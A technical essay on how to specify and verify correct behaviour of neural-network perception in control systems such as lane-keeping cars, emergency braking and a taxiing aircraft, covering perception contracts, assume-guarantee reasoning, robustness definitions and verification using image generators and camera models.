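# Specifying Correctness for Learned Perception in Control Systems

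## The control loop and its learned state estimator

A control system, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a car's cruise control, measures a physical process, compares the measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Sensors rarely measure the wanted quantity directly, so most control systems contain a state estimator, a component that estimates it from raw sensor data. Engineers can usually state how far a reading from a radar or satellite receiver may be from the true value. They now often use a camera and a neural network instead. The network is a program that learns its behaviour from example images rather than following written rules. It can be very accurate, but it comes with no statement of what a correct output would be, which makes it harder to argue that the car or aircraft using it is safe.

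A car that uses a camera to stay in its lane is an example of a control loop with a learned state estimator. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) studies such a car in simulation. At each time step, the camera takes an image, and a network named LaneNet picks out the pixels that belong to lane markings. Ordinary code then fits curves to those pixels and computes the car's distance d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between the car's heading and the lane. A steering program converts these two numbers into a steering angle. The car then moves, which changes the next image.

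### The loop as an equation

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

The state x(t) holds the physical quantities at step t, here the car's position and heading. The environment e is everything else that changes the image, such as light, fog or the road surface. The state estimator h covers both the camera and the network. It takes the true state and the environment and produces an estimate z, here the pair (d, ψ) as computed from the image. The controller g turns the estimate into a command. The plant f, which is the car as described by equations of motion, turns the present state and the command into the next state. These parts form a closed loop, in which each estimate affects what the camera records next.

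Two of the three functions, g and f, have short formulas. For g, Hsieh and colleagues use a standard steering rule that sets the steering angle to δ = ψ + arctan(K·d/v), capped at the wheels' mechanical limit, where v is the speed and K a tuning constant. For f, they use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel. In each time step Δt, the car shifts sideways by v·sin(θ+δ)·Δt and its heading θ changes by (v/L)·sin(δ)·Δt, where L is the distance between the axles. Nobody can write down a formula like these for h. Hsieh and colleagues split it into a camera function and a network, and remark that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematical about the camera function, because nobody knows how it depends on light and road surface.

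The equation is also a simplification because e stays fixed throughout a run and h has no memory, whereas a real perception system may combine several frames.

### Why engineers separate estimation from control

An engineer could train a single network to map images directly to steering angles. The argument for two stages, one that estimates the state and one that computes the command from the estimate, comes from a result in control theory called the separation principle. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) sets out the basic case, in which the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost to minimise is a sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. The best command is then u = K·x̂, where K is the gain an engineer would choose if the state were known exactly and x̂ is the state estimate from a Kalman filter. The filter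 predicts the state from the plant's equations and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. One person can therefore compute K from the plant and the cost while another designs the filter from the plant and the noise, and the combined controller is still optimal.

Georgiou and Lindquist point out that early proofs of this result often assumed, without checking, that the size of the estimation error does not depend on the control law. The assumption needs checking because commands influence later measurements. In the linear case it holds under suitable conditions, because the effect of the commands cancels out of the error. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) gives a more general version of the result, but there the estimator has to pass on a full probability distribution over states, given everything observed so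 far.

The camera car does not meet the conditions for either version of the principle. The bicycle model is nonlinear, and LaneNet's pipeline outputs two numbers and no distribution. Its error also varies from view to view, and the steering determines the next view. Miao and colleagues therefore claim only that the two-stage design preserves optimality "loosely speaking" and under appropriate assumptions. The principle also concerns average cost, whereas a safety argument requires a bound on the estimation error.

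Conventional sensors come with such limits. The US government's standard for the civilian GPS signal, *2020 SPS performance standard* (2020), is still in force according to the government's page *Performance Standards & Specifications*. Each satellite broadcasts a figure for its own accuracy, and the standard sets the error tolerance for a healthy signal at 4.42 times the upper bound implied by that figure. An error beyond the tolerance without a timely alert counts as a major service failure, and the standard also defines a probability for such failures. Others can then check the signal against the standard. The FAA's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2021) compared measurements from six sites with a range-error limit of 30 metres, which the signal may exceed for only 0.06 percent of the day globally. The largest error it found was 15.33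 metres.

Guaranteed error limits often hold only under certain conditions. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar has a guaranteed error limit if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser has one if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantees, though the designers expect it to work well.

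### Safe states, invariants and operating conditions

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs of a component are acceptable. We can easily specify safety for the whole car by defining its state as unsafe when its distance from the lane centre reaches half the lane width. Specifying the network's acceptable outputs is hard because nobody can define a lane in terms of pixel values.

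The reachable states are all those at which the loop can arrive from its permitted starting states, in any permitted environment. The system is safe if none of them is unsafe. Listing them is hopeless for a car, so engineers look for an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, use the kind that a verifier can check one step at a time. The set must contain every starting state, and every step that begins inside it must also end inside it. That single-step check then covers runs of any length. (Miao and colleagues also use a weaker notion, the control invariant set, which requires only that some command exists that keeps the state inside.)

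A stripped-down car shows how an error limit enters such a proof. Suppose that at each step the controller removes a fraction k of the estimated distance from the centre, so that d(t+1) = d(t) − k·z(t), with k between 0 and 1. Suppose too that the estimate z differs from d by at most r. Then

|d(t+1)| ≤ (1 − k)·|d(t)| + k·r

If the car starts within a distance D of the centre and r is no larger than D, the right-hand side never exceeds D, so the set |d| ≤ D is invariant. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so if the sensor's error is guaranteed not to exceed 0.3 metres, a car that starts within the lane stays within it.

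If the sensor is replaced with a network that has an average error of 5 centimetres on a test set, the proof cannot start, because an average does not give a value for r. If low sun makes the network err by 1.2 metres in the same direction for a whole stretch of road, the controller steers the car towards a point 1.2 metres off centre, and out of its lane. A single bad frame does far less harm. With k = 0.1, one error of 5 metres moves a centred car by half a metre, and later frames bring it back. Accuracy on a test set ignores the order of frames, so it can overstate the harm from isolated errors and understate the harm from persistent ones.

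The invariant must also allow for estimation error. Astorga and colleagues consider a rule that the car must move closer to the centre line at every step. A controller with perfect perception can obey this rule, but one with any real estimator breaks it near the line, where a tiny error puts the line on the wrong side of the car. They relax the rule so that it applies only at some distance from the centre, which leaves room for error and still keeps the car in its lane.

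All of this depends on which environments are permitted. Engineers call the stated range of conditions the operational design domain. FAME's European glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) defines it as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including geography, time of day and road or traffic characteristics. ISO (2023) has standardised a format for writing one down. In the loop equation, it is a set E of allowed values of e. Developers who declare such a set must show that the vehicle is safe inside the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, according to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*. Developers who cannot show enough safety may have to restrict the conditions further.

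Detection is difficult because a vehicle on the road cannot measure every variable in the definition accurately, as Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues note in their survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2025). The quality of the set E also depends on the list of factors used to define it, which Miao and colleagues leave to domain experts.

### The assume-guarantee rule

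The proof for the stripped-down car used only the limit r and did not depend on how the sensor works. Assume-guarantee reasoning generalizes this approach by proving a property of one part under an assumption about the others, then checking the assumption separately.

Let A be a set of pairs (x, z), each a true state together with an estimate that the rest of the system can tolerate in that state. In the example A contains every pair with |z − d| ≤ r, though the permitted error may equally well vary with the state. Let R be a set of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. The rule has two premises:

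- System correctness: for every x in R and every z with (x, z) in A, the next state f(x, g(z)) is in R.
- Conformance: for every x in R and every e in E, the pair (x, h(x, e)) is in A.

If both hold, the closed loop never reaches an unsafe state. In words, if the controller and plant are safe under assumption A, and the perception part satisfies A, the whole is safe. In symbols, with ⊨ for "satisfies":

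(f, g ⊨ Safe, assuming A) and (h ⊨ A) ⇒ (f, g, h ⊨ Safe)

The proof is by induction. The car starts in R, so by conformance its first estimate is tolerable. By system correctness, its next state is then also in R, and the same argument applies at each later step. The network therefore needs to satisfy A only on states in R. Its estimates on images from outside R, such as from the ditch, are unconstrained.

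Astorga and colleagues prove a version of this rule for relations like A, which they call perception contracts. Their theorem also requires the real surroundings to behave in a way that the plant model allows. If the model allows only a certain amount of skidding and an icy road causes more, the theorem no longer applies, whatever the network does.

The two premises need different kinds of evidence. System correctness involves equations and program code, and existing verification tools can often prove it. Mitra and colleagues consider this the main benefit, because it makes decades of work on control systems without learned parts usable again. Conformance involves h, and Astorga and colleagues state that nobody can prove it formally, because no formal description exists of which images correspond to which true states. It must be tested instead, on images for which the ground truth, the actual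 value of the state, is known. Ground truth is available in simulation or on an instrumented track, but not in operation.

The rule also has a probabilistic form, which suits evidence from tests. Vin and colleagues show that if one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, if an estimator stays within its limit in 96 percent of runs and the brakes perform as specified in 99 percent, both do so in at least 95 percent of runs.

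### What a specification would buy

Miao and colleagues observe that large-scale software engineering depends on specifications because they make unit tests and modular design possible. A unit test for a network would take a labelled image, compute the estimate and check whether the pair of label and estimate lies in A. This requires no car, controller or simulated drive. Without A, the tester can still measure the error but cannot decide whether 40 centimetres is acceptable.

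A specification also lets separate teams work independently, as the separation principle did for designers of filters and controllers. The control team designs for any estimate that A allows, and the perception team trains its network until it stays within A. Both teams must interpret the estimate in the same way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient when the interface between components does not preserve their meaning. In the lane-keeping car, for example, the heading θ and the heading difference ψ have opposite signs when the lane runs along the x-axis. If the perception team uses one sign convention and the control team uses the other, both can pass their own tests and the car will still steer the wrong way.

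Networks change often, and Vin and colleagues point out that any change to a system invalidates earlier whole-system tests. Under the assume-guarantee rule, the proof of system correctness depends on f, g, A and R, but not on h, so it still holds when the network changes and only the conformance tests need repeating. This saves less work if A was fitted to the old network's errors, because a new network may be better on average and still err where A allows no error. Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs between network versions as an open question.

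A also helps assign blame after a crash. Investigators who can reconstruct the true state can check each pair of true state and recorded estimate against A. A pair outside A, in conditions inside the operational design domain, points to the perception team. If every pair was in A and the car still left R, the fault lies in the controller or the model of the plant. If the conditions were outside the domain, the investigators would ask why the car was still driving itself. Without A, the perception team can say that the controller should have coped with the error, the control team can say that the error was too large, and neither is wrong.

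A claim that a camera-steered system is safe raises three questions: what exactly the specification is, who checks it and how, and what follows for the whole system. The braking car of Vin and colleagues is an example. Its specification requires a distance estimate within a fixed error limit. The perception system outputs the median of three sensor readings, which is within the limit if at least two of the readings are. A machine-checked proof therefore covers perception in the 35 percent of simulated cases where the guarantees for radar and laser both apply, assuming the manufacturers' figures are true. Simulation covers the other 65 percent. For the whole system, eight hours of testing gave a probability of at least 94.59 percent that the car keeps its distance, at 99.8 percent confidence, compared with 91.55 percent for the same amount of testing on the system as one block. However, the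 simulated camera just adds a little Gaussian noise to the true distance, so the test used no images or neural network.

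## Why correct perception is hard to state formally

In the braking example, the simulated camera produced a distance, which can be compared with the true distance. A real camera produces pixels, and someone has to define the correct answer for a given array of pixels. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry posed this as a problem for formal verification, the field that proves mathematical statements about programs and machines, in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, first circulated in 2016). A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and checks whether the property holds. If it does not, the verifier usually produces a counterexample. The authors consider a module that distinguishes humans from other objects in front of a car, and ask what property it should satisfy and what language could express that property. They suspect that writing the property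 may be impossible where the task resembles a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead.

### No formula over pixels defines a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to write part of the missing definition. They begin with a sufficient condition: an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing. For an image I, their formula is

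Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

The formula omits the standing posture and leaves the head unattached, but these errors are easy to fix. Evaluating the formula on an actual image is harder, because a program must decide whether some patch of pixels is a leg, and "leg" is no easier to define over pixels than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, since the formula explains "pedestrian" in terms of other concepts that nobody can specify either.

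The condition also wrongly excludes a person in a wheelchair and someone whose head is hidden behind a sign, and it wrongly includes a shop-window mannequin. Salay and Czarnecki add a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. This excludes lamp posts but not dogs, and a program can apply it only after determining which pixels belong to the object and how far away it is. Defining a lane as "two parallel light stripes on a dark surface" also misclassifies some cases, since it excludes lanes with worn paint and includes wet tyre tracks in low sun.

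Salay and Czarnecki suggest description languages closer to images, such as a jointed wire-frame of the body that a program can fit to the pixels. But the version they cite learns its parts partly from examples, so some of the definition comes from the same kind of data used to train the network it is supposed to evaluate.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, went further and learned the definition. They studied a network from the carmaker Audi that computes the next point for a car to drive to, and they wanted to prove that it never directs the car left when the road bends right. Since they could not express "the road bends right" as constraints on pixels, they had people label images and trained a small second network to detect the property from the first network's internal values. A solver then searched for internal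 values at which the second network detects a right-hand bend and the first outputs a forbidden direction. To keep the search realistic, they limited it to the range of values seen in training, so a monitor would have to check that the values stay within that range on the road.

With this method they could prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left in a right-hand bend, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight on there. For other properties, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than chance. Even the successful proof assumes that the second network recognises every right-hand bend. If a fraction γ of all images are bends that it misses, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, and this error rate also has to be measured. Later researchers have mostly described images by the state that produced them, using image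 generators or camera models.

### One state produces countless images

Suppose the car is 30 centimetres left of the lane centre and points straight ahead. The camera may record dry asphalt at noon, wet asphalt under street lamps, a lorry's shadow across the paint, or a smear of mud on the lens. In every case, the estimate should be close to 30 centimetres. This requirement is easy to state in English, but to state it as a condition on the network, someone has to describe the set of all such images.

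According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), verifying camera-steered systems is still largely an open problem, mainly because it requires a model of the sensor and the scene. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry write that it may be impossible even to define all the variables that a model of the environment would need in rush-hour traffic.

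Verification over all pixel values avoids having to decide which images to admit, but Cheng and colleagues report that it always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without any texture. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels with 256 levels per colour can take 256^1,800,000 values, and almost all of these images look like static.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) explains that in most cases there is no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in operation. Specifications therefore tend to cover only a small region around each training image, which leaves out, for example, a road surface that nobody photographed. An image generator or a camera model can formally define a set of inputs, but any proof then holds only to the extent that the model is accurate.

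### Ground truth is not an input of the network

Tools that verify neural networks usually check statements of one form. For a network N with input i, a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs, they check that

for every i: P(i) ⇒ Q(N(i))

Formal specification works well for ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field. The network advises an aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft, based on five inputs that measure quantities such as distance, angles and speeds. One of the nine properties its engineers wrote requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Cordeiro and colleagues describe how this property translates into intervals on the five inputs and a constraint on the output. The engineers could write it because everything it mentions enters or leaves the network as a number.

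For the lane-keeping car, the corresponding statement would be |N(i) − d| ≤ r, where d is the true distance from the lane centre. But d is a hidden variable, a fact about the road that helped produce the image, and N neither takes it as input nor produces it as output. If anyone could write d as a formula over the pixels, the car could use that formula instead of the network.

The statement becomes well formed if it quantifies over states and environments instead of images: for every permitted state d and environment e, |N(camera(d, e)) − d| ≤ r. A verifier then needs a definition of the camera function. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) notes that existing specification languages require the user's variables to be network inputs, or allow only a restricted class of transformations between the two. Vehicle, a newer language that Cordeiro and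 colleagues discuss, lets users define how quantities in the problem become network inputs, for instance by rescaling. But users must be able to write the function down, and they can't do that for the camera.

The same limit appears in current teaching. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) introduce a logic that combines linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers with statements that a network maps certain input numbers to certain outputs. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, an algorithm can in principle decide the truth of any sentence in this logic. Students learn to state that a network sorts its inputs, that two networks agree on a set of inputs, or that a loan decision ignores the applicant's gender. They cannot state that an animal classifier is correct, because they would have to define formally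 when a picture shows a dog. Without that definition there is no sentence to decide, so faster algorithms would not help.

### A network can be robust and wrong

Much of the verification of image networks therefore concerns a property that needs no ground truth. A classifier is locally robust at an image i if it gives the same answer for every image close to i:

for every i′ with ‖i′ − i‖ ≤ ε: class(N(i′)) = class(N(i))

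*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses this definition and measures closeness by the largest change in any single input value, so every pixel may change by up to ε. For a network that outputs a number, the analogous condition is that the output changes by at most a small δ.

The robustness formula doesn't include the true answer, so a network that reports "no pedestrian" for every image is robust at every image for every ε. A lane network that always reports a distance of zero is equally robust, but a car that relies on it never corrects its position.

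Robustness is a somewhat stronger requirement when it is defined around a labelled image. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) gives a version in which no small change to the image may move the network's answer away from the correct label. A network that meets this requirement is right in a small region around the image, provided that the changes do not alter what the correct label is. But distance between pixel values is a poor guide to distance between scenes. If the car moves 10 centimetres sideways, pixels at the edge of a lane marking change from asphalt grey to white, which is a far larger change than any ε that verifiers use. A distant pedestrian may occupy so few pixels, and differ so little from the background, that removing her is a small change.

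*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) points out that a network's robustness in one set of neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in others. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that every non-trivial classifier fails to be locally robust at some point, whatever the value of ε, so a specification cannot require robustness everywhere. If we move in steps smaller than ε from an image that the network classifies as a pedestrian to one that it does not, the classification must change between two neighbouring images, and the network is not robust at either. One response is to require stable classifications only where the network is confident, but a network can be confident in a wrong classification.

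Seshia, Desai and colleagues propose "semantic robustness", which requires the network to answer similarly for images of similar scenes. Two scenes count as similar if the cars, people and road in them are similar. This corrects the mismatch between pixels and scenes, but it requires a function that turns scenes into images. It also still compares the network's answers only with each other, so the lane network that always reports zero satisfies it too.

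### Some images do not determine the state

A child stands behind a parked van, hidden from the camera. The image would be the same without the child, so any network given only this image has to produce the same answer with or without the child, and it can't be right in both cases.

For lane keeping, suppose that glare turns the whole image white, and that two positions x₁ and x₂, one metre apart, both produce it. An estimate within 0.3 metres of x₁ is at least 0.7 metres from x₂. In general, if two possible positions differ by more than 2r, no single estimate is within r of both. The conformance premise of the assume-guarantee rule, which covers every state in R and every environment in E, is then false for any network of this kind, however well somebody trains it. (A system that remembers earlier frames can narrow the possibilities, though less and less the longer the glare lasts.)

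The designers can exclude glare from the operational design domain, in which case the car must detect glare and stop relying on the camera. Or they can weaken the specification so that the network may abstain or return a range of positions that must contain the true one. Salay and Czarnecki allow for this with partial specifications, which permit one or more outputs for each legal input.

A weaker specification is easier to satisfy in useless ways. A network is never wrong if it always abstains or always returns the full width of the lane. The specification must therefore also limit how often the network abstains and how wide a range it returns. Those limits depend on how long the car can drive safely without an estimate, which a perception team cannot determine from its images.

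### Acceptable error depends on the rest of the system

The same difficulty arises with ordinary numerical errors. The simplified car in the previous section could tolerate any error up to 0.9 metres, the space it had on each side. With the same network and a persistent error of 0.6 metres, the car would stay in that lane but leave one 2.8 metres wide, where it has only 0.5 metres on each side.

The effect of a heading error also depends on the lane-keeping car's speed v, while the effect of a distance error does not. Under the car's steering rule with tuning constant K, and for small angles, an error of Δd in the distance adds K·Δd to the sideways speed, and an error of Δψ in the heading adds v·Δψ. A heading error of one degree therefore adds about 17 centimetres per second of sideways speed when the car drives at 10 metres per second, and about 52 when it drives at 30. A different steering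 rule would give different figures.

Which classification errors matter depends on the manoeuvre. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a car which only has to avoid people can treat every obstacle alike. Engineers can specify the requirement "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and meet it with radar or laser sensors and conventional code. But if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it must identify which one is the pedestrian, and engineers face the grounding problem again.

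Most network verifiers treat the network in isolation, as *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) observes, so they cannot account for such considerations. The tolerance r has to come from an analysis of the controller and the plant, as it does in a perception contract. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) nevertheless judges that recent stochastic and neural-network contracts offer no complete or straightforward way to specify vision-based systems. A limit in metres defines the tolerable error, but the set of images over which it must hold remains undefined.

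### Is a labelled test set already a specification?

A practitioner might object that a labeled dataset, such as 100,000 images each paired with the correct answer, is already a specification. Unlike Ped1, it is precise, and any computer can check a network against it.

A list of labelled images gives the right answer for each image in it. It also records the labellers' decisions on questions that no formula captures, such as whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. The images are a sample of the conditions in which someone expects the system to work.

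The 100,000 labelled images do not specify the correct answer for any other image. A program that stores them with their labels and answers "no pedestrian" to anything else gets a perfect score. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set covers only a finite number of examples. They work with ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, which assumes that every component has complete safety requirements. By their count, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each method, about half of its verification and testing methods cannot be used without a specification, even if engineers can understand the implementation.

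The practitioner can reply with statistics. If the images are independent random draws from the conditions of use, nobody tuned the network on them, and none shows an unacceptable error, then the true rate of such errors is below about 3 in 100,000, with 95 percent confidence. This is a valid inference about unseen images, and the program with the stored answers would fail a test on fresh draws. But at 30 frames per second, a rate just below this limit would still mean about three unacceptable frames an hour, and the limit does not cover a new city or a change of season. More importantly, the calculation counts unacceptable errors, and the labels do not determine which errors are unacceptable. The tester needs the relation A to decide that, and once A is specified, the test set becomes evidence of conformance.

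Salay and Czarnecki ask developers to write the strongest partial specification they can and to set requirements for the data set, which should cover the range of inputs and include extra examples of dangerous ones. The extra examples help find failures that a random sample would rarely include. However, with these examples added, the error rate on the data set does not estimate the error rate on the road unless someone knows how common each kind of case is and corrects for it.

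## Specifying over images: generated runway views and modelled cameras

The requirement |N(camera(d, e)) − d| ≤ r would be ready for a verifier if somebody could write down the camera function. A driving simulator already contains something like it, a program that turns a description of a scene into a picture. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed making that program part of the statement to verify. Let s be the simulator's settings, such as the shape of the road, the weather and the position of every pedestrian. Let g be the rendering program (not the controller, as in earlier formulas) and p the perception network. The network is correct if

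p(g(s)) = s for every s in S

This requires no definition of a pedestrian, because s already includes the position of each simulated pedestrian. The network need not recover irrelevant settings, and small errors are harmless if the rest of the car can tolerate them, so Girard-Satabin and colleagues relax the condition to ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε. They also keep perception separate from decision-making, which would let engineers prove p correct once and recheck only the decision module when the car moves to a country with different traffic rules.

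The method is difficult to apply because a solver needs g as a logical formula, and a realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of settings. Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave the translation of g to future work. Their example uses black-and-white images in which each obstacle is one white pixel, and the network must order a change of direction if any white pixel lies in the bottom half. As they acknowledge, an obstacle has a formal definition in such images, so the example avoids the problem the method is meant to solve. They postponed the example's results to a later version of the paper.

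### Replacing the renderer with a network

Verifiers can handle neural networks, so one option is to replace the rendering program with a network trained to imitate it. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) did this in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* for a car that estimates its distance from a lane marking. They collected 10,000 simulated images with known distance d and angle θ, reduced each to 16 × 16 pixels, and trained a network G to produce the image from d and θ. Joining G to the perception network P gives a function from d and θ to an estimate of d. They divided the range of positions into 400 cells and used a solver to check whether |P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres holds throughout each cell.

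For each cell, the solver finds a proof or a counterexample, or fails to decide. A counterexample is a distance and an angle, so engineers learn where the network fails without interpreting a strange picture. A proof establishes the conformance premise for every position in the cell, with G in place of the camera. But Serrano and colleagues trained G and P on the same 10,000 images, so neither the network nor its test covers road conditions missing from that data.

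*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to a closed loop. A Cessna 208B taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance d from the centreline and its heading error θ, and the controller sets the steering angle to φ = −0.74·d̂ − 0.44·θ̂, where the hats mark estimates. The images come from the X-Plane flight simulator, and the network receives them as 8 × 16 grey pixels.

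Katz and colleagues trained the image generator as a conditional generative adversarial network. One network generates an image for a given state, another is trained to distinguish generated images from the training images, and the two are trained against each other. The state alone does not determine the image, because whether a dash of the centreline is in view also depends on how far along the runway the aircraft is. The generator therefore takes two latent variables as further inputs to account for such variation. Most verifiers could handle only simple architectures, so the researchers then trained a plain ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce the first generator's output.

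Joined to the perception network, this generator reduces an input of 128 pixels to four numbers, d, θ and the two latent variables. The verification then runs as follows. Katz and colleagues divide the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can cause, over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. The equations of motion,

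d(t+1) = d(t) + v·Δt·sin θ(t)
θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ(t)

turn these limits into a rectangle of possible next states, and every cell that overlaps the rectangle counts as reachable. If no chain of reachable cells leads off the runway, the starting cell is safe. If some chain does, the result is inconclusive, because the rectangles are larger than the true sets of next states.

The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position if its heading error is fairly small. The inconclusive cells on the runway are near its edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrinks within 16 seconds to an invariant near the centreline. The proof doesn't require choosing an error limit r, because it uses whatever errors the network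 makes on generated images. But each new version of the network requires repeating the whole analysis, whereas with a perception contract the proof about the controller would still hold.

The theorem covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measure recall, the share of training images that lie close to some generated image. They compute the Euclidean distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce, then plot the share of images within each distance. Changing a single pixel from white to black gives a distance of one. A second generator, a plain network trained adversarially instead of by copying, scored worse, as they expected from looking at its images. Those images showed the runway only as it looks between two dashes, so a proof based on this generator would not have covered the dashes.

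In the better generator's worst match, an edge line was slightly rotated. This supports the claim that the generator reproduces its training data, but those data come from a simulator and cover only 200 metres of one runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. After a first round of verification, they also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. The change barely affected recall, and removing flawed images is reasonable, but it shows that the people doing the verification partly choose which images the theorem covers.

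### Rounding errors and computing time

The rectangles and cells add possibilities the real system does not have, and the excess grows with every step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) traces this excess to two causes. Within a step, the method of Katz and colleagues combines the largest steering angle in a cell with the largest heading error, even if no single state has both. Between steps, it rounds the result up to whole cells.

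Cai, Fan and Bak address the first cause by analysing the motion and the joined network together, which preserves the link between each state and its command. They address the second by chaining two or three steps into one large network and rounding only at the end. On the taxiing aircraft, the invariant shrank from 661 cells with the old method to 383 with the first change and 240 with both. The loop and the generator were the same in all three cases, so the old invariant was almost three times as large as it had to be.

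They also verified an emergency braking system that uses convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Its image generator produces 24 times as many output values as the one for the runway. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. When they rounded after every step, they could not prove any cell safe, even for a car that is almost stationary and almost 60 metres from the obstacle. At 0.3 metres per second, a car moves 1.5 centimetres in a step of 0.05 seconds, but rounding allows it to reach the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide, so after enough steps the car in the analysis hits the obstacle.

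Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe with three steps chained together. Simulation found collisions from 3,463 others, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided. Reducing the controller's rate from 20 actions a second to 5 cut the undecided share from 38.7 to 3.5 percent, but made the car brake slightly worse. Engineers who chose between these controllers by counting proved cells would therefore pick the one that brakes worse.

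Two other groups avoided part of the rounding on the taxiing aircraft. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions, and within each region the network is a single linear formula. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) took 44 hours to compute all 93,298 regions for a modified version of the loop that assigns one image to each state. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, instead treat the motion as continuous. They replace the joined network with a set of linear formulas plus a margin of uncertainty, which lets them use existing tools for continuous motion. Somebody must still prove that the network stays within that margin. This check is a benchmark in the field's annual contest, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026),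 so the small runway network of 2021 is still used to test verifiers.

### Cameras described by geometry

A generator can produce images that no camera would take and omit ones that a camera would take. If the scene is simple enough, geometry determines the image exactly. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) describes a runway as two white lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, on a black background. The camera is an ideal pinhole that produces a 16 × 16 pixel image, in which a pixel is white if a line passes through it and black otherwise.

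In a pinhole camera, a point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears at a position proportional to X/Z. A ReLU network cannot compute this division exactly, because it can represent only piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image, plus one product term. This moves the division into the change of coordinates. Whether the line crosses the edge of a given pixel then depends on the signs of four linear expressions, which ReLU units can compare. The network needs 68 units per pixel for each line, or 17,408 units per line at this resolution. All its weights follow from the geometry, so it needs no training data.

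They join this camera network to a landing controller with two layers of 128 units and verify the loop in two stages. First, they divide the states into 4,096 cubes and assume that the command anywhere in a cube differs from the command at its centre by at most µ. They raise µ until the aircraft could enter an unsafe region, which gives 1.1 as the largest tolerable value. Then they use a network verifier to check that the joined network stays within this limit in every cube. The two stages correspond to system correctness and conformance, but the contract limits commands instead of estimates.

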